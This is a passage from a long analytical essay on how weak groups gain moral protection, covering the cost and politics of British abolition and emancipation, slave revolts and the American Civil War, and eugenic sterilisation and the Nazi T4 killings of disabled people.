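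That trade is difficult to value because a merchant who stopped carrying slaves lost only part of that business if his ship could carry something else. Excluding exports to West Africa, lost private trade makes up 1.32 of the 1.78 percent. The whole 1.32 percent would have been lost if the ships, workers and capital had stood idle for sixty years. If they earned half as much in other trades, the total cost falls to 1.12 percent, and if they earned nine-tenths as much, it falls to 0.59 percent. The article doesn't say how far its figures already allow for these other earnings. If they don't, the true cost was probably well below 1.78 percent, since shipowners had sixty years to find other cargo.

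The estimate also requires assumptions about what would have happened if Britain had never banned the trade. British traders might have kept half of the business until the 1860s, or lost it to competitors. Even the trade's actual profits are uncertain. Rönnbäck, Daudin and colleagues (2026), in *Benefitting from brutality?*, call its profitability one of the most contentious issues in the field, and have pooled the surviving accounts of slave voyages to study it.

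Even 0.59 percent is more than twice what rich countries later gave in untied aid, and few of them have sustained a comparable effort for sixty years. But Britain did not pay back all it had earned from the trade, despite the popular claim that it did. Lester quotes Eltis's finding that, in absolute terms, the British spent almost as much on suppression between 1816 and 1862 as they had made in profits in the same number of years before 1807. Eltis added that the profits had been a larger share of national income, and British traders had been making them for some two centuries.

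The cost people expected from abolition is better evidence of their motives than the actual cost. Opponents energetically publicised the likely costs, yet in 1806 Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, replaced its long-serving member of Parliament, a well-known defender of the West Indian interest, with a supporter of abolition. But abolitionists expected other countries to follow Britain quickly, which would have made the ban far less costly. Britain's behaviour after this did not happen is therefore better evidence of commitment than the vote of 1807.

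### What the Dissenters wanted

Kaufmann and Pape write that most Britons had long thought slavery immoral, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the early 1780s. They attribute the change mainly to religion. The movement drew its core support from Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Congregationalists who worshipped outside the Church of England. Kaufmann and Pape also count Methodists as Dissenters. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 percent of the adult population in 1807.

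Dissenters had grievances of their own. The law made them pay tithes to the Church of England and marry in its chapels, and kept them out of the universities and many public offices. In the colonies, planters harassed and sometimes killed Dissenting missionaries, whose teaching made slaves less willing to accept their condition. Anglican ministers who depended on the planters for their income condoned these attacks, and the Church itself owned two plantations on Barbados. Many Dissenters saw slavery abroad and religious oppression at home as parts of one corrupt system, so attacking one was a way to weaken the other.

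Recent events seemed to confirm the Dissenters' fear that God would punish England. Many people took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign of God's anger, which may be why the movement grew in that decade. In 1807, with Britain at war with Napoleon, the abolitionist James Stephen told his readers to look "to Africa and to the West Indies for the sources of his wrath". Anyone who believed this had reason to discount the planters' warnings about lost trade, since a merchant might reasonably give up part of his income to save his country from ruin.

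Fear of this kind counts as a moral motive, but it differs from sympathy. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that feelings of kinship with Africans motivated the abolitionists much less than the wish to purify England. The abolitionists knew little about African cultures and hoped to turn freed slaves into pious Christians. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that people will almost never make large sacrifices purely for foreigners, and are more likely to make sacrifices that help foreigners as part of a programme of reform at home.

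This conclusion may rely too heavily on what abolitionists said in public. A campaigner who grieved for Africans had good reason to talk about divine punishment to people who did not grieve for them. The Sheffield cutlers who petitioned against their own trade gave its inhumanity as their reason, and they did not mention danger to England in the part of the petition that Kaufmann and Pape report. Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge that they built their theory from this one case, so the case cannot show how widely the theory applies.

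### How a minority moved Parliament

In 1788 abolitionist committees sent Parliament 102 petitions with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791 and 1792 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost 20 percent of the adult male population. Nobody in Britain had used petitions on this scale before. Contemporaries noted that more people had signed the petitions than had elected the Parliament that received them.

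Abolition still took another fifteen years. The House of Commons voted for it in 1792, but the House of Lords set the measure aside, and further bills failed repeatedly between 1795 and 1805. Mullen lists political reasons historians have suggested, including divided cabinets, the royal family's hostility and the strength of the West Indian interest in Parliament. After the French Revolution, conservatives also associated abolition with the Jacobins (French radicals) and feared a slave insurrection. The moral campaign first peaked long before the law changed, so public conviction was not enough by itself.

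Few members of Parliament had firm views on abolition. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the Commons had about thirty committed abolitionists and between twenty and thirty-six reliable supporters of the West Indian interest. The outcome depended on the hundreds of members in between, who had other priorities. The Tories, the conservative party that governed almost continuously from 1784 to 1830, were under pressure to give more people the vote and to relax the laws against Catholics. Abolition was an easier concession, because its effects would fall mainly overseas and would not weaken the elite's hold on power. The Whigs, the aristocratic party more open to reform, supported abolition because it fitted their programme and met less resistance than their other proposals.

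Politicians usually expect something in return for supporting another group's cause. The abolitionists could offer only respectability, since they disagreed among themselves about most other issues and would not compromise on slavery. A government that voted with them could claim to have listened to the public. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", after the American term for trading votes.

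Several things made this bargain more attractive in 1806 and 1807. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, so patriots could oppose slavery without sounding like revolutionaries. Prime Minister William Pitt died in January 1806, and a Whig-dominated coalition took office. According to the historian Petley, defenders of the trade had long argued that it supported British sea power, but the Haitian Revolution, the naval victory at Trafalgar and new abolitionist arguments had weakened their case. Blackburn adds in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that Parliament knew the United States would probably end slave imports in 1808 and wanted to deny the Americans the "moral capital" of acting first.

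These circumstances explain the date better than the motive. Trafalgar made abolition safer but didn't give anyone a reason to want it. A government can win moral capital from abolition only if people already think the slave trade is shameful. In May 1806 the government presented a partial ban, on supplying slaves to captured French colonies, as a way to avoid strengthening territory that France might recover. An opponent accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of hiding abolition behind the national interest. Grenville replied that if this were true he would be glad, "not of the disguise, but of the abolition". The complete ban followed early the next year.

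The campaigners gained more direct power in 1832, when Parliament gave the vote to many middle-class men. Dissenters then made up about 21 percent of the electorate. In the general elections between 1835 and 1857, the two main parties' vote shares differed by 4 to 16 percentage points. A 6-point lead would disappear if 3 percent of voters changed sides, which is equivalent to about one Dissenter in seven. Anti-slavery societies used this voting power before the 1832 election by publishing lists of the candidates who had pledged to support emancipation and those who had not. Between 140 and 200 of the pledged candidates won.

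The campaigners therefore had leverage over Parliament, although the people they campaigned for had little. Enslaved people in the colonies could revolt, as they did in Jamaica in 1831, but captives on a ship bound for Cuba could not threaten a British government.

Lester emphasises the politicians' calculations, and thinks Kaufmann and Pape in effect agree with an earlier historian who called British antislavery a humanitarianism of self-interest. That description fits many politicians, but not the voters they were trying to please, since abolition made most of those voters poorer. The leverage view is right that Parliament responded to power, but the people who held that power were using it for somebody else. If the same convictions had been confined to people without votes, money or organisations, they would probably have achieved much less.

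### Warships and sugar

Other countries did not follow Britain's example. Many agreed in principle to stop trading in slaves, but slavers avoided British patrols by changing flags, and ships carried an average of 525,000 captives across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. Britain could have settled for keeping slaves out of its own colonies, but it increased its effort to stop the trade. According to Kaufmann and Pape, it kept fewer than ten ships off West Africa on average before 1835, about fifteen from 1835 to 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s.

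The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan assembled new archival data on these patrols in *The Long Campaign*, published in Explorations in Economic History in 2025. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, the patrols took up more than 14 percent of the fleet at their peak in the late 1840s and early 1850s. Eltis, whom Lester quotes, gives a similar estimate of about 15 percent of the warships in service and nearly 10 percent of the navy's men at a peak in the mid-1840s. Britain kept ships on patrol during the Opium Wars and the Crimean War, but Eltis shows that it sharply reduced their number in 1840 and again from 1854 to 1856, when it needed them elsewhere.

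The patrols had a modest direct effect. They captured about 1,600 ships and took some 150,000 people off them, while more than two million others crossed the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Lester disputes that those 150,000 people were simply set free. Many had to serve apprenticeships in British colonies.

The trade fell sharply only after Brazil, its largest remaining market, passed a law against it in 1850 and began to enforce it. Britain influenced that decision. Parliament had authorised the navy in 1845 to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape can therefore credit British efforts as a whole, including diplomacy and force, with ending about 80 percent of the Atlantic trade, while Eltis thinks the patrols themselves did very little.

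Material interest does not explain the patrols well. British planters wanted the navy to deprive their Cuban and Brazilian rivals of slaves, but by the late 1830s the planters had little political influence, and most Britons would have gained from cheaper tropical goods. The naval bases in West Africa were far from the valuable sea routes. The campaign also damaged relations with France and led to war scares with the United States and Spain.

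In 1850 William Hutt, a member of Parliament who had led an inquiry into the patrols, proposed ending them. Sullivan records in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* that Parliament defeated the motion. Gwee and Tan found principled opposition behind such votes. This is the most direct evidence of conviction in the whole campaign, because the patrols brought Britain no direct economic benefit and members had to vote publicly.

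The votes are not conclusive evidence of conviction. Some members argued that Britain would lose prestige if it gave up the policy, and the Foreign Office had had a slave trade department since 1821, so habit and concern for reputation may have helped keep the policy going. The votes also came more than forty years after the ban, so they cannot show why an earlier Parliament passed it.

The sugar duties tested these convictions more severely. They favoured sugar from British colonies over cheaper foreign sugar grown by slaves, and cost British consumers between 5 and 5.5 million pounds a year from 1835 to 1846. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to remove the preference. Abolitionists objected that this would increase the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil, 33 Whig members deserted the government, and it fell. The episode is impressive because most abolitionists also believed in free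 trade, but it is not a clear test of conviction because the duties also protected West Indian planters.

In 1846 the supporters of cheap sugar won, and Parliament voted to equalise the sugar duties. Planters in Cuba and Brazil responded by growing much more sugar. By the late 1840s, slavers were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the trade's peak in the 1780s. Britain was therefore buying more slave-grown sugar while sending more warships to intercept the slavers.

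The difference in cost probably explains much of this. In Kaufmann and Pape's table, higher sugar prices cost the country almost five times as much as the whole suppression effort. Families noticed the price of sugar whenever they bought it, but few could have said what they paid for the squadron. British moral commitment was strong enough to maintain an expensive policy for decades, but not to keep the one that ordinary consumers felt most directly.

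### Paying the slave owners

The 1807 ban freed no one already enslaved in the colonies. Abolitionists had hoped that planters who could no longer buy replacements would treat their slaves better, but this did not happen. In some places the ban made slaves a more attractive investment. *Capital and Coercion* (Martins 2026) found that the ban drove up slave prices in the Cape Colony, where households went on accumulating slaves for decades because of their value as financial assets. In 1823 the abolitionists began a second campaign, for emancipation. In 1833 they presented 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain.

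Parliament's 1833 act gave slave owners 20 million pounds in compensation. This was about 5 percent of a year's economic output, or roughly 25 pounds for each of the 800,000 people the act was to free. Researchers have documented awards to 46,000 owners, according to a case study for REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. The former slaves received nothing and had to keep working for their owners as "apprentices" for several years.

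Marginal Revolution treats the payment as evidence of moral principle and as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. William Wilberforce, the abolitionists' former leader in Parliament, thanked God on his deathbed that England was willing to pay it. Britain's national debt was already more than twice its annual output, and officials expected the payment to require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years. Unlike the estimates of lost trade, the measure of this sacrifice does not depend on what might have happened otherwise.

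But most abolitionist leaders and ordinary supporters opposed compensating slave owners, because they denied that anyone could legitimately own another person. Working-class radicals objected to paying rich planters out of their taxes, but most of them had no vote. Kaufmann and Pape think the payment passed because the upper-class members who still dominated Parliament, including many Whigs, did not want to set a precedent against private property. By then the planters had fewer than twenty supporters in the Commons, too few to block emancipation alone.

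The 20 million pounds therefore shows that Parliament was willing to spend a great deal to end slavery, which counts in favour of the moral explanation. It also shows that Parliament thought the country had to compensate the owners for their loss but not the slaves for theirs. Under the accounting rule, compensation kept the cost of emancipation the same but moved it from the owners, who would have resisted, to taxpayers, most of whom accepted it. Moral commitment could therefore end slavery without being strong enough to make the owners bear the loss.

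The early end of apprenticeship suggests that the commitment went further than the original bargain. Owners treated their apprentices no better than they had their slaves, and in 1837 the abolitionists started another national campaign, arguing that the country had paid its 20 million pounds and slavery was continuing. In March 1838 a motion to end apprenticeship at once won 215 of 484 votes in the Commons, although the leaders of both parties opposed it. After more petitions and public meetings the government gave in, and apprenticeship ended that August, two years before the owners' claim to unpaid labour was due to expire.

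## How far enslaved people won freedom by their own force

British campaigners spoke for people who could also act for themselves. Cut sugar cane spoiled unless it was milled within a day or two, so enslaved people could threaten an estate's crop by withholding their labour. They worked slowly, broke tools, ran away and sometimes revolted. Unlike hens, they could make their work depend on how their owners treated them, though the owners could respond with whippings, soldiers and hangings.

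It is hard to say how much leverage resistance gave enslaved people, because they often resisted but rarely won freedom. In eighteenth-century Jamaica, violent outbreaks occurred every five years on average (Reckord, 1968, *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831*). Two wars won freedom for small communities in the mountains, but slavery continued on the plantations. According to a summary of Christopher Leslie Brown's interview with 80,000 Hours, slaves in other civilisations also periodically attacked slavery, but no lasting moral campaign against it followed. Enslaved people's leverage therefore falls somewhere between that of the West Virginia miners and that of the hens, because they could always do their owners some harm, but seldom enough to end slavery.

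### Haiti, 1791 to 1804

In 1789 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had close to half a million enslaved people and about 30,000 whites, and grew roughly two-fifths of Europe's sugar. In August 1791 enslaved people on its northern plain rose and burned hundreds of plantations. French troops could not put the revolt down. Two years later France was also at war with Britain and Spain, and Spain was recruiting rebel leaders, among them Toussaint Louverture, by offering them freedom. The French commissioners badly needed soldiers, so in August 1793 one of them, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, declared everyone in the northern province free. The National Convention in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies in February 1794.

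Many deputies in Paris believed in the principle, but the timing suggests that the revolt was decisive. France had proclaimed the rights of man in August 1789 and then left slavery in place for more than four years.

Napoleon's attempt to restore slavery in 1802 is even better evidence, because French law and opinion were the same for Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue, but emancipation survived only in Saint-Domingue, where the freed people could defend it. The decree of 1794 had freed people in both colonies. In Guadeloupe, French troops defeated the Black soldiers who resisted, and slavery returned until 1848. In Saint-Domingue, yellow fever killed much of the French force, and the former slaves, who had a larger army than Guadeloupe's, won and declared independence on 1 January 1804.

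The war probably killed more than 100,000 of the colony's Black inhabitants and tens of thousands of European soldiers. The planters lost their property, and in 1804 the new government killed most of the French who remained. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs, mainly to compensate the former planters, in return for recognising Haiti's independence.

The Haitian Revolution at first hindered abolition in Britain. Opponents in the 1790s pointed to the burning plantations as proof that talk of freedom led to massacre, and abolition stalled for more than a decade. The memory still affected the terms of emancipation forty years later, when, according to King's Collections' *Emancipation*, legislators had Haiti's example in mind. The revolt gave the rebels leverage over France, but it may have reduced sympathy for the enslaved among people it frightened elsewhere. Some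 writers nonetheless credit the revolution with ending slavery well beyond Haiti. A review of Eric Williams's work on the history site Bunk, for example, calls it the revolution "that led to abolition".

### The Jamaican strike of 1831

Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, planned a strike for the end of the Christmas holiday in 1831. *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean Hasten the End of Slavery* (Gott, 2020) recounts that the strikers planned not to return to the sugar plantations and believed the king had already freed them. "We have worked enough already," one told a missionary who tried to dissuade him. On 27 December, a fire on the Kensington estate marked the start of a revolt across the western parishes. *Revolutionary Jamaica* (Age of Revolutions, 2017) puts the number of rebels at 20,000 to 60,000 of the island's 300,000 enslaved people. They mostly attacked property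 and killed few whites. Soldiers and militia suppressed the revolt within about two weeks and killed hundreds of people, many by execution after the fighting ended.

The British campaign had helped cause the revolt. Abolitionists in the House of Commons began to press for immediate emancipation in April 1831. According to Reckord, Jamaican planters responded by holding public meetings where they talked openly of armed revolt against Britain and of help from the United States. Enslaved people heard about this, and they already had an organisation in the religious meetings that had grown up around the mission churches. After the revolt, the planters blamed the missionaries. White mobs destroyed chapels, and the authorities arrested several missionaries.

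Parliament passed the emancipation act twenty months after the fire at Kensington. On one reading, the revolt had made slavery too dangerous and expensive to keep. Age of Revolutions takes a strong version of this view, in which enslaved people won emancipation in the colonies and British abolitionism served as effective propaganda. On the other, the reprisals mattered more. British Baptists and Methodists learned that planters were hanging fellow church members and pulling down chapels. Abolitionists used the punishments that followed revolts as evidence of the owners' brutality, according to Making Freedom's *Abolishing Enslavement*.

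If Parliament acted because of the danger, support for emancipation should have risen as soon as news of the revolt arrived, especially among members with ties to the threatened colonies. If it acted because of the reprisals, support should have risen after the missionaries told their story, especially where Dissenters were strong.

The debates do not settle the matter, because speakers used both arguments. Abolitionists warned owners that they could lose all their property in another revolt. Their leader in the Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton, argued in May 1832 that the British public would not keep paying for a war against people struggling for their rights. In his argument, the danger depended on British sympathy for the rebels, since a public without it might have paid for as many soldiers as the planters needed.

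The votes in Parliament are more informative. News of the revolt reached London in February 1832. In May, the Commons rejected Buxton's motion for immediate emancipation by 162 votes to 90, according to the encyclopedia entry *Abolition of Slavery*. Fear of another revolt was evidently not enough to persuade that House. The missionaries William Knibb and Thomas Burchell gave evidence to a Commons committee only that summer, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Ministry of Education's *The Impact of Slave Revolts on Emancipation*. This order of events favours the view that the missionaries' evidence helped change Parliament's position. But the Reform Act and a general election also came between the May defeat and the 1833 act, so the change may owe more to new voters than to the missionaries.

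The Jamaican revolt was not enough by itself to end slavery. Abolitionists had adopted immediate emancipation as their goal in 1830 and flooded Parliament with petitions that winter, a year before the revolt. Large revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara (now in Guyana) in 1823 had not ended slavery, even though a British missionary died in prison under sentence of death after the second. In Virginia, Nat Turner led a revolt in August 1831, four months before the Jamaican one. The state's House of Delegates debated gradual emancipation but rejected it by 73 votes to 58, and the legislature then tightened the laws on Black preaching and assembly. Virginia's slaveholders governed themselves, while Jamaica's were subject to a Parliament in which abolitionists had votes.

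### What owners might gain from emancipation

Revolts could also have worked by changing what slave owners wanted. Suppose an owner in Bristol earns 400 pounds a year from enslaved people in Jamaica. At an interest rate of 10 percent, he values this income at 4,000 pounds. Parliament considers a bill that would free them and pay him 2,500 pounds in compensation, so he opposes it. Then a revolt convinces him that each year he has a 5 percent chance of losing everything, which lowers the value of his income to about 2,530 pounds. New taxes to pay for troops take another 50 pounds a year and lower the value to about 2,220 pounds. This is less than the compensation, so he asks his member of Parliament to support the bill.

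Without the offer of compensation, the slaveholder would still keep his slaves, since an investment worth 2,220 pounds is better than nothing. In this example the revolt lowers the price of emancipation, but British taxpayers must still be willing to pay it.

In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, Leon-Ablan (2024) tested this idea on 192 English and Welsh borough constituencies. Leon-Ablan used compensation claims to identify where slave owners lived and in which colonies they held slaves. A constituency was more exposed to revolts if more of its residents owned slaves in colonies that had large revolts between 1823 and 1832. It counted as supporting abolition if one of its members sided with the abolitionists in at least one of seven votes in June and July 1833.

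The more exposed constituencies were more likely to support abolition. Leon-Ablan estimates that the revolts account for 37 to 43 of the 89 constituencies that did. In the 1832 election, exposure did not predict whether a candidate pledged to emancipation stood or won, which suggests that these places had not been unusually hostile to slavery beforehand. The pattern also appears within Jamaica, when only slaves in the four parishes where the revolt took place count towards exposure.

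This is the best quantitative evidence that revolts influenced Parliament, but the draft has weaknesses. Although slave prices in Jamaica fell after a smaller revolt in 1823 and 1824, as the theory predicts, the price series stops before the larger revolt of 1831. Leon-Ablan also reports that ownership in colonies without large revolts had no effect on votes. However, the estimated effect for one of those colonies, St Vincent, was slightly larger than Jamaica's, though less precise, so the comparison cannot rule out that ties to any slave colony had a similar effect.

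A more serious difficulty is that the seven votes concerned the terms of emancipation. In one, the abolitionists wanted the freed people to receive wages during their apprenticeship, and lost by 324 to 42. In another, they wanted to cut the owners' compensation from 20 million pounds to 15 million. An owner who had come to support emancipation because of the compensation should have wanted his MP to vote against both proposals. The revolts may well have influenced these constituencies, but perhaps for another reason. For example, towns with many West Indian connections may have heard more about the reprisals. Leon-Ablan found that after a revolt, petitions for abolition increased more in exposed constituencies, which is consistent with either explanation.

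Figueroa and Fouka (2023) explain petitions and parliamentary votes by industrialisation, which they argue gave power to groups within Britain that had different values and little economic interest in slavery. Their account helps to explain why emancipation followed the revolt of 1831 and not the one of 1823. It is also compatible with a smaller role for the rebels, who made delay look dangerous and provoked the planters into attacking people British voters sympathised with. The 1831 revolt probably brought emancipation forward, though nobody can say by how many years.

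### Flight and military service in the American Civil War

When the American Civil War began in April 1861, about four million people were enslaved in the United States, and President Abraham Lincoln had promised to leave slavery alone in the states where it existed. In May, three enslaved men whom the Confederates had put to work on fortifications escaped to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. Its commander, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them and called them "contraband of war", because their labour would have helped the enemy. Others followed, and by 1865 perhaps half a million people had reached Union lines. Their escape weakened the Confederate economy, and many of them then worked for the Union army.

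Union policy changed as enslaved people fled to Union lines. In March 1862 Congress forbade the army to return fugitives. In January 1863 the Emancipation Proclamation declared enslaved people in rebel-held territory free and opened the army to Black men. About 180,000 joined, roughly a tenth of all Union soldiers, and nearly 40,000 of them died. Lincoln defended the proclamation in August 1863, arguing that Black men would not risk their lives for the Union without a strong motive, so the government had to keep its promise of freedom. A year later he said that the Union could not continue the war without them. This was leverage in the full sense, since the soldiers could make their service conditional on their freedom.

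Escape did not have this effect in peacetime. The 1860 census counted only 803 fugitives in the previous year, and federal law required the free states to send them back. Enslaved people gained more leverage when their owners went to war with a government whose army was close enough to reach. That war came after Northern voters elected a president from an antislavery party and Southern states seceded in response, so enslaved people had not brought it about by themselves.

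The historian Matt Karp, in Catalyst (2019), calls the armed resistance of enslaved Southerners essential to the Confederacy's defeat, but stresses that an elected antislavery party carried out legal emancipation. Introducing an interview with Karp in *How the Antislavery Movement Ignited a Political Revolution* (2020), Day and Uetricht write that the movement combined moral appeals with demands that served the material interests of ordinary Northerners. Armed resistance, moral conviction and material interest therefore all played a part, and the war they contributed to killed around 700,000 soldiers. The government's need for Black soldiers fell sharply after 1865, and federal protection of the freed people did not last long after Reconstruction ended in 1877.

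### Anderson's argument about resistance

Resistance can also change what people believe. In the Prindle Institute's 2018 podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson argued that resistance by the oppressed had helped to correct powerful people's biases about slavery. She holds that moral rules are principles everyone could accept, and that powerful people are poor judges of what others can accept because they can impose their own rules and ignore complaints.

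American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Abolitionists could dispute this indefinitely without convincing them. But enslaved people kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south to ask for enslavement. Anderson regards every act of resistance as a declaration that the person did not accept the system. Strikes and revolts also disrupt ordinary life, which makes it harder for powerful people to keep ignoring that message.

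Anderson thinks bias distorted the reasoning of abolitionists too. The French philosopher Condorcet recognised that both women and slaves had rights. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but thought most slaves should wait decades for freedom, partly because he feared the plantation economy would collapse. In the abstract of her lecture *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) extends the argument to the years after emancipation. Freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms on which they would work, and in her view this won them more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them.

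If she is right, a revolt can increase moral concern as well as make refusal harder. But it doesn't always increase concern, as the British reaction to Haiti in the 1790s showed.

In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Tam disputes Anderson's account of Britain. Tam points out that most participants in the campaign against the slave trade were white Britons. Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano contributed but were a small minority. Enslaved people had also rebelled throughout history, so their resistance cannot by itself explain why the breakthrough came between 1787 and 1807. Tam argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong but failed to act because of shared social expectations. In this account, the campaigners succeeded by making abolition a matter of national honour.

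Anderson could reply that people can know slavery is wrong and still have a biased idea of what freedom requires. The emancipation act supports her, since it compensated only the owners, and the government had at first wanted the apprenticeship to last twelve years. Parliament did not need the agreement of enslaved people, few of whom would have accepted those terms.

Some critics object that Anderson draws a general law from American slavery. The objection is only partly fair, because she also discusses Haiti, Jamaica and Britain, but all her main examples concern slavery. Legislatures have passed laws against cruelty to animals and children, who did not organise to demand them. If moral progress required mass resistance by the oppressed, animals and future generations could never benefit from it.

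A defender of Anderson's view can answer that resistance may be the most reliable way to correct bias, but not the only one. People who write laws for a silent group have to guess what it needs, and nobody in the group can tell them when they are wrong. On this weaker reading, animals and future people can still gain protection, but it is likely to be narrower and worse designed than what they would have demanded. Anderson has sometimes made a stronger claim, though. Tam quotes her as writing that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their desires. Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade counts against that claim, since Parliament could have let the trade continue.

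Enslaved people had some leverage of their own and gained more leverage from allies with armies, votes or money. Even the Haitian rebels, who came closest to winning alone, benefited from a war between the European powers. The history of slavery is therefore mostly evidence about a group with some leverage, and it shows that a weak group's resistance can achieve a great deal when powerful people are already divided over how to treat it.

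## Disabled people: from killing on economic grounds to legal rights

Slave owners had a financial reason to keep enslaved people alive, but officials in the early twentieth century often regarded disabled people in institutions as nothing but an expense. The history of disabled people, including their later gains, shows how badly a state can treat people it considers useless and what can protect them.

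### Sterilisation

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise people in its institutions whom it judged likely to have "feeble-minded" children. Carrie Buck's foster parents had sent her to an institution after she became pregnant, which she said was the result of rape by a relative of theirs. Her lawyer was a former director of the institution and hardly contested the evidence. Historians have since found no good reason to think she or her daughter was intellectually disabled.

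Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a state which could ask its best citizens to die in war could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". Virginia also expected to save money by discharging sterilised patients to support themselves. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, the Court's one Catholic, gave no reasons. About thirty states had compulsory sterilisation laws at some point, and surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 people under them.

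American writings on sterilisation inspired a German plan for it in 1932, according to *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article on the history of medicine. The Nazi government made sterilisation compulsory for people with supposedly hereditary conditions in July 1933, and doctors sterilised some 360,000 people by 1939. The rate fell after 1937, when rearmament left Germany short of workers and officials began to exempt anyone who could do a job.

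### How the T4 programme chose its victims

In 1939 officials in Hitler's private chancellery began organising the killing of disabled children, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*. That autumn Hitler secretly authorised the officials to kill adults in institutions too. Historians call the adult programme T4, after the address of its Berlin office, Tiergartenstrasse 4.

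The office sent hospitals and asylums a questionnaire that looked like a statistical survey. One surviving form, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces, required a detailed description of how productive the patient was. Some doctors guessed that the government wanted to draft patients for war work, and tried to protect their patients by exaggerating their incapacity. In Berlin, teams of three physicians decided from the forms alone who should die. Buses took the patients they selected to one of six killing centres, where staff gassed them in rooms disguised as showers. Their families received an urn of ashes and a death certificate with an invented cause.

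Ability to work was a decisive criterion for who was killed. *Exclusion of adults*, a page from the website of the T4 memorial, reports that patients who worked productively and independently had the best chance of survival. Those who could only do simple tasks such as weaving mats or gluing bags were in particular danger. Whether a patient's illness was hereditary made no difference in practice, although the regime said it was cleansing the race of genetic defects. In a preliminary sample of 185 victims' files, about a third of the patients did no work, almost half did mechanical tasks, and only 5 percent did work the institution considered productive.

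Patients who could work had no leverage from their labour, because the regime classed those who refused to work as "useless eaters" along with those who were unable to. Working did not reliably save them either. In May 1940 a district official asked the Weissenau asylum in Württemberg to release his brother-in-law, who worked there all week. The official suspected that the asylum welcomed him as cheap labour. The asylum replied that it had put the man on a transport the day before. The regime killed Jewish patients because of their ancestry, whatever work they could do.

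In 1945 American soldiers found the programme's statistics in a locked cabinet at Hartheim, a killing centre in Austria. One page, reproduced in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hartheim Register*, gives monthly counts of the people killed, or "disinfected", in 1940, which add up to 35,224. By August 1941 the total had reached 70,273. According to the statistics, these people would have lived another ten years on average, and killing them had saved food worth 141,775,573.80 Reichsmarks. This comes to about 55 pfennigs per person per day, or 14 million Reichsmarks a year in total, a trivial sum for a state at war.

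An employee compiled these figures at the end of 1942, so they can't prove that officials killed patients to save money. Historians still disagree about how much economic motives mattered compared with racial ideology. How the doctors chose their victims is better evidence of an economic motive, because it shows what they looked for at the time. In terms of the accounting rule, the officials had no moral concern for these patients, so even a very low cost was enough to condemn them.

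### What families and churches could do

Patients who had lost contact with their families, as often happened after years in an institution, were especially likely to be selected, according to *Family members*, another page on the memorial's website. Relatives who kept in touch could sometimes save a patient by protesting or arranging a last-minute discharge, but this depended mainly on the institution's director and the local authorities. Other relatives accepted the news without protest, and some were relieved.

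*Der Umgang mit Angehörigen der Opfer der Aktion „T4“* (Schmidt-Michel and Müller, 2018) examines how the authorities in Württemberg dealt with the families of T4 victims. By the middle of 1940 many people there had guessed what was happening, and they tried to keep their relatives out of asylums. Admissions to the Weissenau asylum fell from 137 in the first half of that year to 86 in the second. In September the state's interior ministry forbade asylums to discharge patients without its permission. It also let asylum directors keep a few patients on the transport lists who were especially helpful workers. Schmidt-Michel and Müller think this made directors feel they could protect their institution's interests, and made them complicit in the deaths of the patients they did not choose to keep.

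Relatives with power were better able to protect patients. One asylum doctor told the French occupation authorities in 1945 that senior members of the Nazi party had repeatedly rescued their own mentally ill relatives. Another recalled that soldiers had objected very forcefully to the killings, because they had sick brothers or sisters or feared the same fate for themselves. These doctors had reason to present themselves and the families sympathetically. But if their accounts are right, the objections that mattered most came from people the regime needed, and some party members used their influence only for their own relatives.

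The first killing centre, Grafeneck in Württemberg, stopped operating in December 1940 after the SS leader Heinrich Himmler intervened. He was responding partly to public protest, but by then the programme had killed half of the region's asylum patients. Killing continued at other centres, including a new one at Hadamar in Hesse.

Protest inside the system achieved little. In July 1940 the Protestant pastor Paul Gerhard Braune, who ran an institution, sent Hitler a memorandum about the killings and then spent three months in custody, according to *Church representatives*. Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, made his protest public in a sermon on 3 August 1941. He called the killings murder and warned that the same principle would condemn old people, injured workers and soldiers who came home disabled. Copies of the sermon spread across Germany.

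Some officials wanted to punish Galen, but the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, persuaded them to leave him alone. German History in Documents and Images' *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon* attributes this to fear of unrest among Catholics, who liked Galen. On 24 August, three weeks after the sermon, Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings. The sermon was probably not the only reason, since the war against the Soviet Union was stalling and air raids were damaging morale. Those pressures also made the regime more dependent on public goodwill, which gave a popular bishop more leverage.

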